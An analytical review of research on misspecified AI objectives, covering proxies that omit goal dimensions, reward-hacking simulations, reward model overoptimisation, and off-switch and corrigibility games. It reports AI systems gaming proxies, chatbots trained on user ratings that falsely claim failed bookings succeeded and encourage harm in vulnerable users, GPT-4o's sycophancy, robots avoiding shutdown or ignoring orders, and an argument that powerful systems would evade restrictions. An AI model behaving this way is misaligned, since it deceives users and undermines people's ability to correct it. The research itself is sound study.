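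She also objects to the word "fragile", because Yudkowsky's examples remove a component entirely and so are little evidence of what smaller errors would do. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks human. But image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom.

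Grace's argument is about how often learned objectives omit a dimension, and she doesn't claim that a real omission would be harmless. Learning can pick up a dimension the designers never thought of if it affects the human judgements in the training data. But if no rater has the concept or can observe the feature, the data won't capture it. Her analogy with generated faces has another weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, while extremal Goodhart concerns a search for whatever scores highest on a learned measure.

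Her distinction between removing a dimension and getting it slightly wrong holds up well in the example of happiness and beauty. Suppose beauty can fall as low as −10 and the proxy is x + wy, where w is the weight on beauty. With w = 0, true utility ends at −5.7. It ends at about 2 with a weight of 0.01, 5.0 with 0.1, and 6.5 with 0.5, which is close to the best possible 6.64. Each further unit of happiness uses more resources than the last, so even a small weight on beauty eventually stops the trade of beauty for happiness.

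In other worlds, a proxy that includes every dimension with nearly the right weights is as bad as one that leaves a dimension out. In the earlier example, the budget is x + y ≤ 4, true utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, and y can fall to −10. The proxy x + 0.9y has no diminishing returns, so each unit of resources moved from y to x raises it by 0.1, however scarce y has become. The system keeps moving resources until it reaches (14, −10), where true utility is about −1,024. It would end at the same point if the proxy left out y.

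### Close everywhere or close on average

Omitting a dimension is safe if it could make only a small difference to true utility across all the states the system could bring about. If the proxy is within M of true utility in every feasible state, maximising it loses at most 2M, because the proxy can overrate the state it ranks highest by at most M and underrate the truly best state by at most M. When true utility is a sum such as x + y, the loss from omitting a term is at most the width of that term's range. Leaving out beauty therefore loses at most 4.25 if beauty can range only from 0 to 4.25, but could lose as much as 14.25 if it can range from −10 to 4.25. The actual ideal losses in these two cases were 2.40 and 12.32.

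Training and testing usually show only that the proxy is close to true utility on average or in most sampled cases. Cross and colleagues show that this guarantees little. In their model, a system passes an alignment test if its value function is close enough to the human one, and then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call a value function catastrophic if optimising it with increasing power drives expected human value towards its minimum, whatever the starting probabilities or optimisation method.

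Their first theorem covers a finite world in which humans rate no state as perfect and don't value all states equally. If the test allows disagreement on even one state, some catastrophic value function passes. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A value function can match human judgement on the other three settings and give the crash the top score. Ten such switches have 1,024 settings, so a value function could match human judgement on 99.9 per cent of them and still give a crash the top score. If humans rate some states as perfect, the test can allow slightly more disagreement, because a catastrophic function has to get all of those states wrong as well.

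The second theorem concerns a continuous world, where a function passes the test if the probability that it differs from the human value function by more than α is below β. For every α and β above zero, some catastrophic function passes. The proof takes the human value function and adds a narrow spike at the worst state. The spike can be so thin that the test almost never samples it, but a powerful enough optimiser will concentrate on it.

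In the third framework, the proxy objective includes every attribute that humans care about and always increases with each one. Cross and colleagues consider the frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, some proxy lowers human value to a given level η or below exactly when some state on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. In their example, a restaurant system's objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but some ways of trading them off lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

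Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under compactness and with low enough lower bounds, every proxy that omits a dimension does harm. Cross and colleagues prove much less, only that some proxies that include every dimension may do harm. They concede that their spiked function is not very natural and that their results don't show how likely training is to produce such a function. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training yields, which they do not have.

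### Heavy-tailed errors

One way to model the error probabilistically is to treat the proxy score as true utility plus a random error, and then ask how much of the highest score comes from each. Suppose a system picks the option with the highest proxy score out of a million. True utility across the options follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent of it. If the errors follow the same distribution, the chosen option's expected true utility is about 3.4, compared with about 4.9 if the system could choose by true utility directly. Using the proxy loses some utility, but choosing from more options keeps improving the expected result.

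Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. For example, the chance of an error above t might be 1/t² for every t above 1. The largest of a million errors will then typically be around 1,000, while true utility hardly ever exceeds 5. The option with the highest proxy score almost certainly has an enormous error, and its expected true utility is close to 0, the same as for a random pick. With only ten options, the proxy would still have helped. According to Cross and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which "catastrophic Goodhart" is likely in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system optimises a learned prediction of human ratings.

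In this example, optimisation brings true utility back down to the average of the options, but no lower. If the options are ordinary chatbot answers, that average is mediocre, but if they are arbitrary arrangements of matter, it is the worthless future described in the extremal Goodhart argument.

When the proxy omits a dimension, its error depends on true utility. In the world of happiness and beauty, the proxy exceeds true utility by −y, so the largest errors occur where beauty is worst, and choosing states with large errors can push true utility well below average. The lower bound on beauty limits the error. If that bound is very low, the proxy can overrate a state by a huge amount, which is why lower bounds and heavy tails play similar roles in the two kinds of model.

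In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the worst case is plausibly the default. Under strong optimisation, they expect the developer's utility to become negatively correlated with the proxy and possibly to fall without limit. Part of their case is that training always leaves some error in meeting its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops early. But an error that stays small in every reachable state does little harm, so their conclusion also needs evidence about how large the errors are and where they occur. They reply that developers can't locate in advance the point at which stronger optimisation becomes harmful, which is a good reason for caution even if the default is milder than they think.

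### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, examines the question in terms of how much information the proxy contains. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the system brought them about. The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment, and the system then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

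They define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. The second, V̄, is the best expected result when a fully informed system optimises an objective that contains no information about those preferences. They consider worlds where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it, because a competent system with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world.

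Their main theorem states that a proxy which keeps performance at V† or above must carry at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here p is the highest average chance, over possible environments, that a capable system can bring about any one particular outcome. D is the relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two probabilities, of V† from V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ measures how much results vary under the uninformed objective. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because most of the acceptable outcomes a designer might specify will turn out to be unattainable, so she needs a long list of alternatives.

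The requirement can be modest or enormous. With V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Language models train on far more text than that, although only part of it is informative about preferences. For a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover the alternatives. That would be prohibitive, but only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare among all outcomes, and no one has measured how rare they are.

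The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. This rules out goal dimensions, which are features that let someone judge new outcomes by what they share with old ones. A person who values beauty, for example, can rank states she has never seen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, with equal value within each group and independent values between groups. They argue that p stays tiny, on the assumption that all outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. But if a group is as broad as "people are alive and well", a capable system could bring about some member of it in nearly any environment, so p is close to 1 and most of the burden disappears. The theorem therefore makes a strong case against objectives that amount to long lists of approved outcomes, but a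 much weaker one against objectives that capture general features.

### Extinction as the limiting case

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) presents the most extreme version of the claim, that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The paper calls this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law because it concerns only the limit of unlimited optimisation, which may be physically out of reach. The paper takes no position on whether the claim is true and proves no theorem. It sets out a representative argument for the claim and examines what a model would need to contain to test that argument.

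The argument has four steps. First, people cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, a system with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources. Third, humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Fourth, restrictions on the system's actions will fail if it is powerful enough, since it could manipulate people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

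The second step is a real-world counterpart of Theorem 1's assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources. The third step supplies a lower bound. For human survival that bound is zero people, and hardly anyone would accept it in exchange for gains elsewhere, so Actual Balance clearly holds if the objective omits survival. The remaining doubt is whether nearly every goal creates unlimited demand for resources. Grace mentions two kinds of goals that might not, those that are easy to satisfy completely and those that concern only the near future.

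Kovarik and colleagues derive from each step a condition that a model must meet to test the argument. The things people care about must not be basic elements of the model. Almost everything in its environment must be modifiable, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the model must include at least one of the ways around restrictions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fails the first condition because well-being is one of its coordinates. The models of Cross and colleagues and of Marklund and colleagues also fail it, because human value is assigned directly to states, attributes or outcomes. All three models can show how optimising the wrong function leads to bad results, but none can test whether the result would be extinction.

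A model that met every condition might be too complex to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful systems, which would create the danger that the experiments are meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it is real. But they allow that the question of AI risk might break down into independent sub-problems, each simple enough to model separately.

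## Do real systems sacrifice what their objective omits?

Extinction is hard to test for, but researchers can more easily test the milder prediction that a system trained on a proxy will give up things people care about that the proxy leaves out. In most of these tests, researchers choose a true reward, train a system on a proxy that differs from it, and then score the system by the true reward. A proxy can differ from the true reward in many ways, and only a few of these experiments remove a goal dimension altogether.

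### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test in 2022. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings: steering a few of the cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies and sorted them into their three classes of error. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

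| Setting | Proxy | Class of error | Does true reward fall as networks grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, sharply |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
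| Pandemic | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes, sharply |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting in place of the score | Ontological | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not sharply |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions, because the agent switches to a different strategy once its network passes a certain size. In the traffic simulator, agents with small networks merge their car from an on-ramp onto the highway, which briefly slows the cars already there. Agents with large networks instead park the car on the ramp. Average speed rises because the highway traffic no longer has to make room, but the people in the parked car never get to work.

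The trouble here is that average speed was a bad stand-in for commute time. The pandemic proxy is a much clearer case of omission. The simulator models a population based on Austin, Texas, and each day the agent can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which has five stages. The proxy includes infections and the severity of the restrictions, while the true reward also includes political cost. Agents with large networks learned to tighten the rules early, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy did well on everything in the proxy. It did badly on political cost, because strict rules are unpopular when the hospitals look empty.

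The diabetes proxy also leaves out the cost of insulin. It measures only the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, whereas the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits and insulin, to a patient without much money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 in the study and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger network used enough extra insulin to make its treatment cost more overall. A patient whose insurer pays for insulin might well prefer that treatment, so whether the proxy omits a goal dimension depends on which patient's utility counts as the true one.

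In Riverraid, leaving out the true goal did no harm. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, then measured the ordinary game score. The score rose with network size, even though the proxy did not include it, because larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. However, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

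Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four ontological proxies and the one scope proxy. That fits the idea that even a small weight on a dimension gives it some protection, but nine proxies are far too few to show this. The table also covers only changes in network size. When an agent trained for longer on the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, its true reward rose and then fell. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and one of the acceptable traffic policies had a single hidden layer of four units.

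Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. For the proxy that omits political cost, their three detectors had a 45, 60 and 88 per cent chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The test included only 13 policies, so luck may explain much of the best score.

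### Comparing proxies with ordinary behaviour

A falling curve shows that a larger network does worse than a smaller one, but not that people would have been better off without the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of these simulators and added a comparison with a base policy. They count a result as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves true reward lower than under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in each setting. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

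| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with the best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The pandemic proxy again leaves out political cost. Training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6 points, while training on the proxy did 17.3 points worse than the base policy. This is probably the most direct evidence that a system can sacrifice an omitted dimension badly enough to leave people worse off than before. The loss varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 7 points.

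In the diabetes simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues take the patient's health as the true reward and use a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. Under this proxy, the true reward ended about eight times as far below zero as under the base policy. In the 2022 version, the patient's budget suffered because the proxy measured only health.

All of these proxies correlated with the true reward under the base policy, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have warned a designer. Checking it later might not help much either. Pan and colleagues found that the correlation for trained agents was lower than early in training but still positive in most cases, even where true reward had fallen. The exception they report is average speed as a proxy for commute time.

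The column headed "best penalty" comes from a method that discourages the system from reaching situations the base policy seldom reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under the same policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions, and is zero if they behave identically. With r = 0.5, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.27. If the system gets the same proxy gain by departing further from the base policy, so that χ² = 4, the formula guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 1.46. The guarantee holds only if the system never does anything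 the base policy would never do.

The penalty worked much less well in the one simulator with a clean omission. In traffic and diabetes, the best version recovered about 85 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it recovered only 21 per cent. This may be because the base policy already had a high political cost, which staying close to that policy would preserve, but one simulator isn't enough to tell. The figures also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. A designer who doesn't know which dimension is missing can't choose the strength that way or calculate r.

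### Learned proxies

Modern language models usually learn from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises such a predictor too hard. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. A language model from the GPT-3 series was then optimised to score highly on the proxies.

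The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the system from its original behaviour by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another name for relative entropy). If the gold score starts at zero, it follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α sets the initial rise and β the eventual decline. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 candidate answers. It is back at zero when d = 4, which takes about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found the similar form d(α − β log d). They worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

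*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on an explicit proxy score. The paper measures success by how often GPT-4 prefers the system's answers.

These curves closely resemble the one for true utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, as Gao and colleagues note. They suggest that a proxy may fail to depend on relevant features once optimisation takes it beyond its training data. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because true reward would keep rising under them.

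Still, nobody removed a dimension in this experiment. The proxies were given the same text as the gold model and trained on its judgements, so they could in principle have learned everything that affected those judgements. Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning that true reward declined more slowly, and more data generally helped too, so the decline looks like a result of imperfect learning. If the labels had left out some dimension, a larger proxy trained on more of them would not be expected to learn it.

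*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measures the effect of adding more comparison data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could produce. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, the results don't show whether √(log M) or log M fits better, but both fit far better than M or √M.

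Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit of the same form, which holds however a designer uses the comparisons. Their result concerns what it takes to learn the gold model's preferences more accurately, and doesn't cover preferences that the gold model leaves out. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their own study. People's labels can differ from what they actually want, and an experiment that treats the labeller as the truth can't detect the difference. The gold model may also be an unsafe target. Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models and decided against training a system on the gold reward, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that too.

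Larger systems didn't always make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original behaviour, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. This contrasts with the phase transitions in the simulators, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

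### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train chatbots on user feedback, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had trained to be safe. The same model also played the users and supplied their ratings, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied the ratings.

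In one setting, users ask the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. Users can't see the error, so whether a booking exists affects their rating only through what the chatbot tells them. This makes the setting a good test of an omitted dimension. Users gave worse ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and after training it often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip.

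Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered people away from booking even more than before. Adding one missing dimension, honesty about the outcome, had shifted the harm to behaviour the filter didn't catch. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in other settings, so this doesn't always happen.

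In the therapy setting, some simulated users want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward the chatbot for encouraging them. This is a different kind of error, because their feedback favours harm to their welfare instead of just leaving welfare out. Even when only 2 per cent of users behaved like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else reasonable advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, showed no difference from the original model. A loss that falls entirely on a small group is easy to miss in an average, even if the goal dimension is well known.

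No real people took part, and some of the scenarios are artificial. In one, the simulated users enjoy the harmful thing the chatbot has talked them into and then rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but argue that the 2 per cent result makes realism less important, since a few such users are enough to cause the problem. That is reasonable for therapy, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. They also found similar effects in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

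### The GPT-4o update

A real case followed within six months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

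On that account, the training error was closer to misweighting than to omission, because the main signal still opposed sycophancy but had less influence. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes something more like an omission. It says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating given right after an answer can't reflect what happens to the user a month later.

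The omission is clearest in the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were favourable and the testers' objection was only an impression. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release.

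The case is weak evidence about training because it rests on OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, without published measurements. OpenAI also made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. The case is better evidence about how institutions treat a dimension that people can sense but have not measured. OpenAI adds that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, since it had seen much less of that use a year earlier. Changes in how people use a model can therefore make a list of what to test outdated, even if nobody's values change.

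### Experimenters can only measure what they know

Pan and colleagues could show that political cost got worse because they had written a formula for it. All of these experiments depend on something similar, whether a true reward, a gold model or a judge with instructions about what counts as harm. Researchers can withhold a dimension from the system, but they must specify it themselves to measure the loss. Experiments can therefore reproduce the omission of a dimension that is too laborious to write down or too hard to measure in practice, but they can't directly reproduce the omission of one that nobody has conceived of.

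The results still have some bearing on unconceived dimensions, because the agent in the pandemic simulator would have received the same reward if nobody had ever heard of political cost. It imposed early restrictions because they improved everything in the proxy, which left out their political cost. An unconceived dimension would suffer in the same way if actions that improved the proxy also harmed that dimension.

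We can't estimate from these experiments whether unconceived dimensions usually stand in that relation. Pan and colleagues built their proxies to study reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues reused three of the simulators because they were known to produce it. The harm in five of the nine cases therefore doesn't indicate how often a randomly chosen omission would be harmful. An omitted goal can also benefit, as one did in Riverraid, and a dimension that no one has conceived of might benefit without anyone noticing.

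## Can a system that is uncertain about its objective allow for a dimension nobody listed?

Most of the systems in those experiments treated their objective as correct and increased its value. Several researchers have proposed that a system should instead treat its objective as evidence about true utility. Such a system keeps a set of candidate utility functions, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes what people write, choose or correct. This approach is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and the starting probabilities are called the prior. The researchers hope that a system unsure of what people value will act cautiously, ask questions and let people switch it off.

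### Treating a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works this out for rewards that designers write by hand. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about, and may drive into it if it takes her reward literally.

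Their robot assumes that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. The true reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w be a candidate for the true weights, and let φ̃ be the average feature totals that result from following Alice's reward in the training environment. The probability that Alice would write that reward, if w were true, is proportional to

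exp(β w·φ̃).

Here w·φ̃ is the value, under the weights w, of the behaviour the designer's reward produces, and β is larger for a better designer. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into a probability for each w.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for any reward Alice might have written. Every possible weight on lava fits her choice equally well. The robot therefore learns something about grass but nothing about lava, and it rightly stays uncertain about lava.

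But uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and +10 on a lava cell, and a short cut across three lava cells saves four steps, each with a penalty of 1. The average weight on lava is zero, so the short cut has an expected gain of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected reward is always equivalent to using the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead plans for the worst weights in a sample drawn from its probability distribution. At worst the short cut scores 4 − 30 = −26, so the robot goes round.

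This caution is indiscriminate, so the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It also requires a reference point, because otherwise, if the features of one action are all zero, the robot picks that action unless an alternative is better under every set of weights in the sample. The researchers compared three reference points, and the average features from training worked best. They suspect this is because their test maps closely resembled the training map.

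### Why the method works for lava

In the simplest tests, the robot's list of features had one for each type of terrain, including lava. Alice's proxy reward omitted lava, but the robot's candidates for true utility included it because the researchers had put it in the feature list with an unknown weight.

The harder tests removed the lava feature. Instead, the robot received 50 raw readings for each cell, and their typical values depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava, which made up 5 per cent of the test maps, because lava gave unusual readings and some of the candidate weightings penalised them. Nobody had to name lava, but it had to look different from safe ground, and a weighted sum of the readings had to be able to penalise it. The method did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

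Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a prior that gives weight to at least a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They mention a robot that knows terrain only by its red, green and blue values. In their illustrations, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow light is red plus green, so any weighted sum of the three colours gives a target the combined value of lava and grass. If lava and grass are both bad, the target must be bad too, so no weights can represent what Alice wants.

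This requirement is called realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still requires a prior over a given space of true rewards. An unlisted dimension of human value usually violates the assumption, and there may be no sign that anything is wrong.

### Growing confident in a wrong answer

Suppose parents rate schools purely by how pupils treat each other. A system tries to learn what the parents want, but it models their ratings as a weighted sum of only two features, test scores and sports facilities, plus random noise. All quantities are in standard deviations from the average. Among existing schools, pupils' behaviour has a correlation of 0.6 with facilities, perhaps because well-run schools tend to have good behaviour and good facilities. Test scores are unrelated to either.

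The system's estimated weights settle at 0 for test scores and 0.6 for facilities. Its uncertainty about each weight, measured as a standard deviation, is roughly 0.8/√n after n ratings, which is 0.08 after 100 ratings and 0.008 after 10,000. The parents give facilities no weight, so after 10,000 ratings the correct weight of 0 is 75 standard deviations from the estimate.

Now the system considers a plan to pay for new facilities by cutting the staff who supervise breaks. Facilities improve by 2 and behaviour worsens by 2. The system predicts that ratings will rise by 1.2, give or take 0.016, but they fall by 2. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because even with a weight of 0.56, five standard deviations below the estimate, the system still predicts that ratings will rise.

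The system's model describes the existing schools quite well, since facilities help predict ratings there. More ratings of similar schools only make the system more confident in that model. Ratings of schools with good facilities and badly behaved pupils would lower the weight on facilities, but the system would still have no term for behaviour.

Adding more candidates of the same kind doesn't help either. If none of them depends on behaviour, neither their probability-weighted average nor the worst case among them does. When every candidate increases with the listed features, the average is another subset proxy, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to it. A system could be uncertain among any number of these objectives and still drive the dimension they all lack to its lower bound.

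### Would the system let people stop it?

A system with the wrong idea of human values might still be safe if people could switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the human knows whether the plan is good or bad, because she will stop it if it is bad. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5.

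The incentive disappears if the robot is certain. A robot sure that the plan is worth 2 gets 2 by acting, and only 1.8 by waiting for a human who is wrong one time in ten. The school system is almost sure that its plan will please parents, so by its own model a parent who presses the off switch has probably made a mistake.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. A missing dimension is a clear case of the second problem, because the system cannot learn a preference it cannot represent, however much it watches the human.

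Other work also finds that deference depends on what each side knows. A theorem in *Human Control* (2023) shows that a robot that learns its human partner's values will obey a shutdown request if the human never makes one unnecessarily and the robot knows what the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the robot private information and finds that it sometimes avoids shutdown even when assisting a perfectly rational human.

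*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a robot with a faulty model can do. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the robot value the bad case at +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so she loses on average however she plays.

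Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can get an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations where the button works, it does, and the average is negative again.

The error Carey considers is a wrong sign rather than an omitted dimension, but he argues that many kinds of mistake in the model would have similar effects. The theorems about deference require the robot's beliefs to be properly formed, and a shutdown button is meant for cases where they are not. Carey would prefer a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates safety from the main task by giving safety rewards strict priority over the task reward.

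### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A system might instead notice that its list of features is too short. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a fallible human. The robot infers her preferences from her orders, then does what it thinks she would want, even if that means disobeying. If it has the right features and uses its evidence optimally, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better when she makes mistakes.

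Milli and colleagues then changed the robot's list of features in simulations with ten possible actions at each step. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct list and still did better than a blindly obedient robot. When features were missing, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the blindly obedient one.

In one of their examples, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two feature weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best choice. If a human orders the middle action because of a feature missing from the robot's model, the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

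Milli and colleagues use such conflicts as a warning sign. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order been the first. A robot that acts on the best-fitting weights should nearly always pass this check if its features are right. If it often fails, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

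Carey describes a case that this check would miss. A human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts her choice perfectly every time and concludes that its model is sound. When it acts for itself, it performs the bad version every time. This comes close to a case with an unconceived dimension, because the robot lacks the distinction it would need to notice the disagreement.

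Many methods for learning people's preferences assume a fixed value for how closely behaviour matches those preferences. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate this value, β, together with the preferences. If β is low for every candidate set of preferences, none of them explains what the person is doing.

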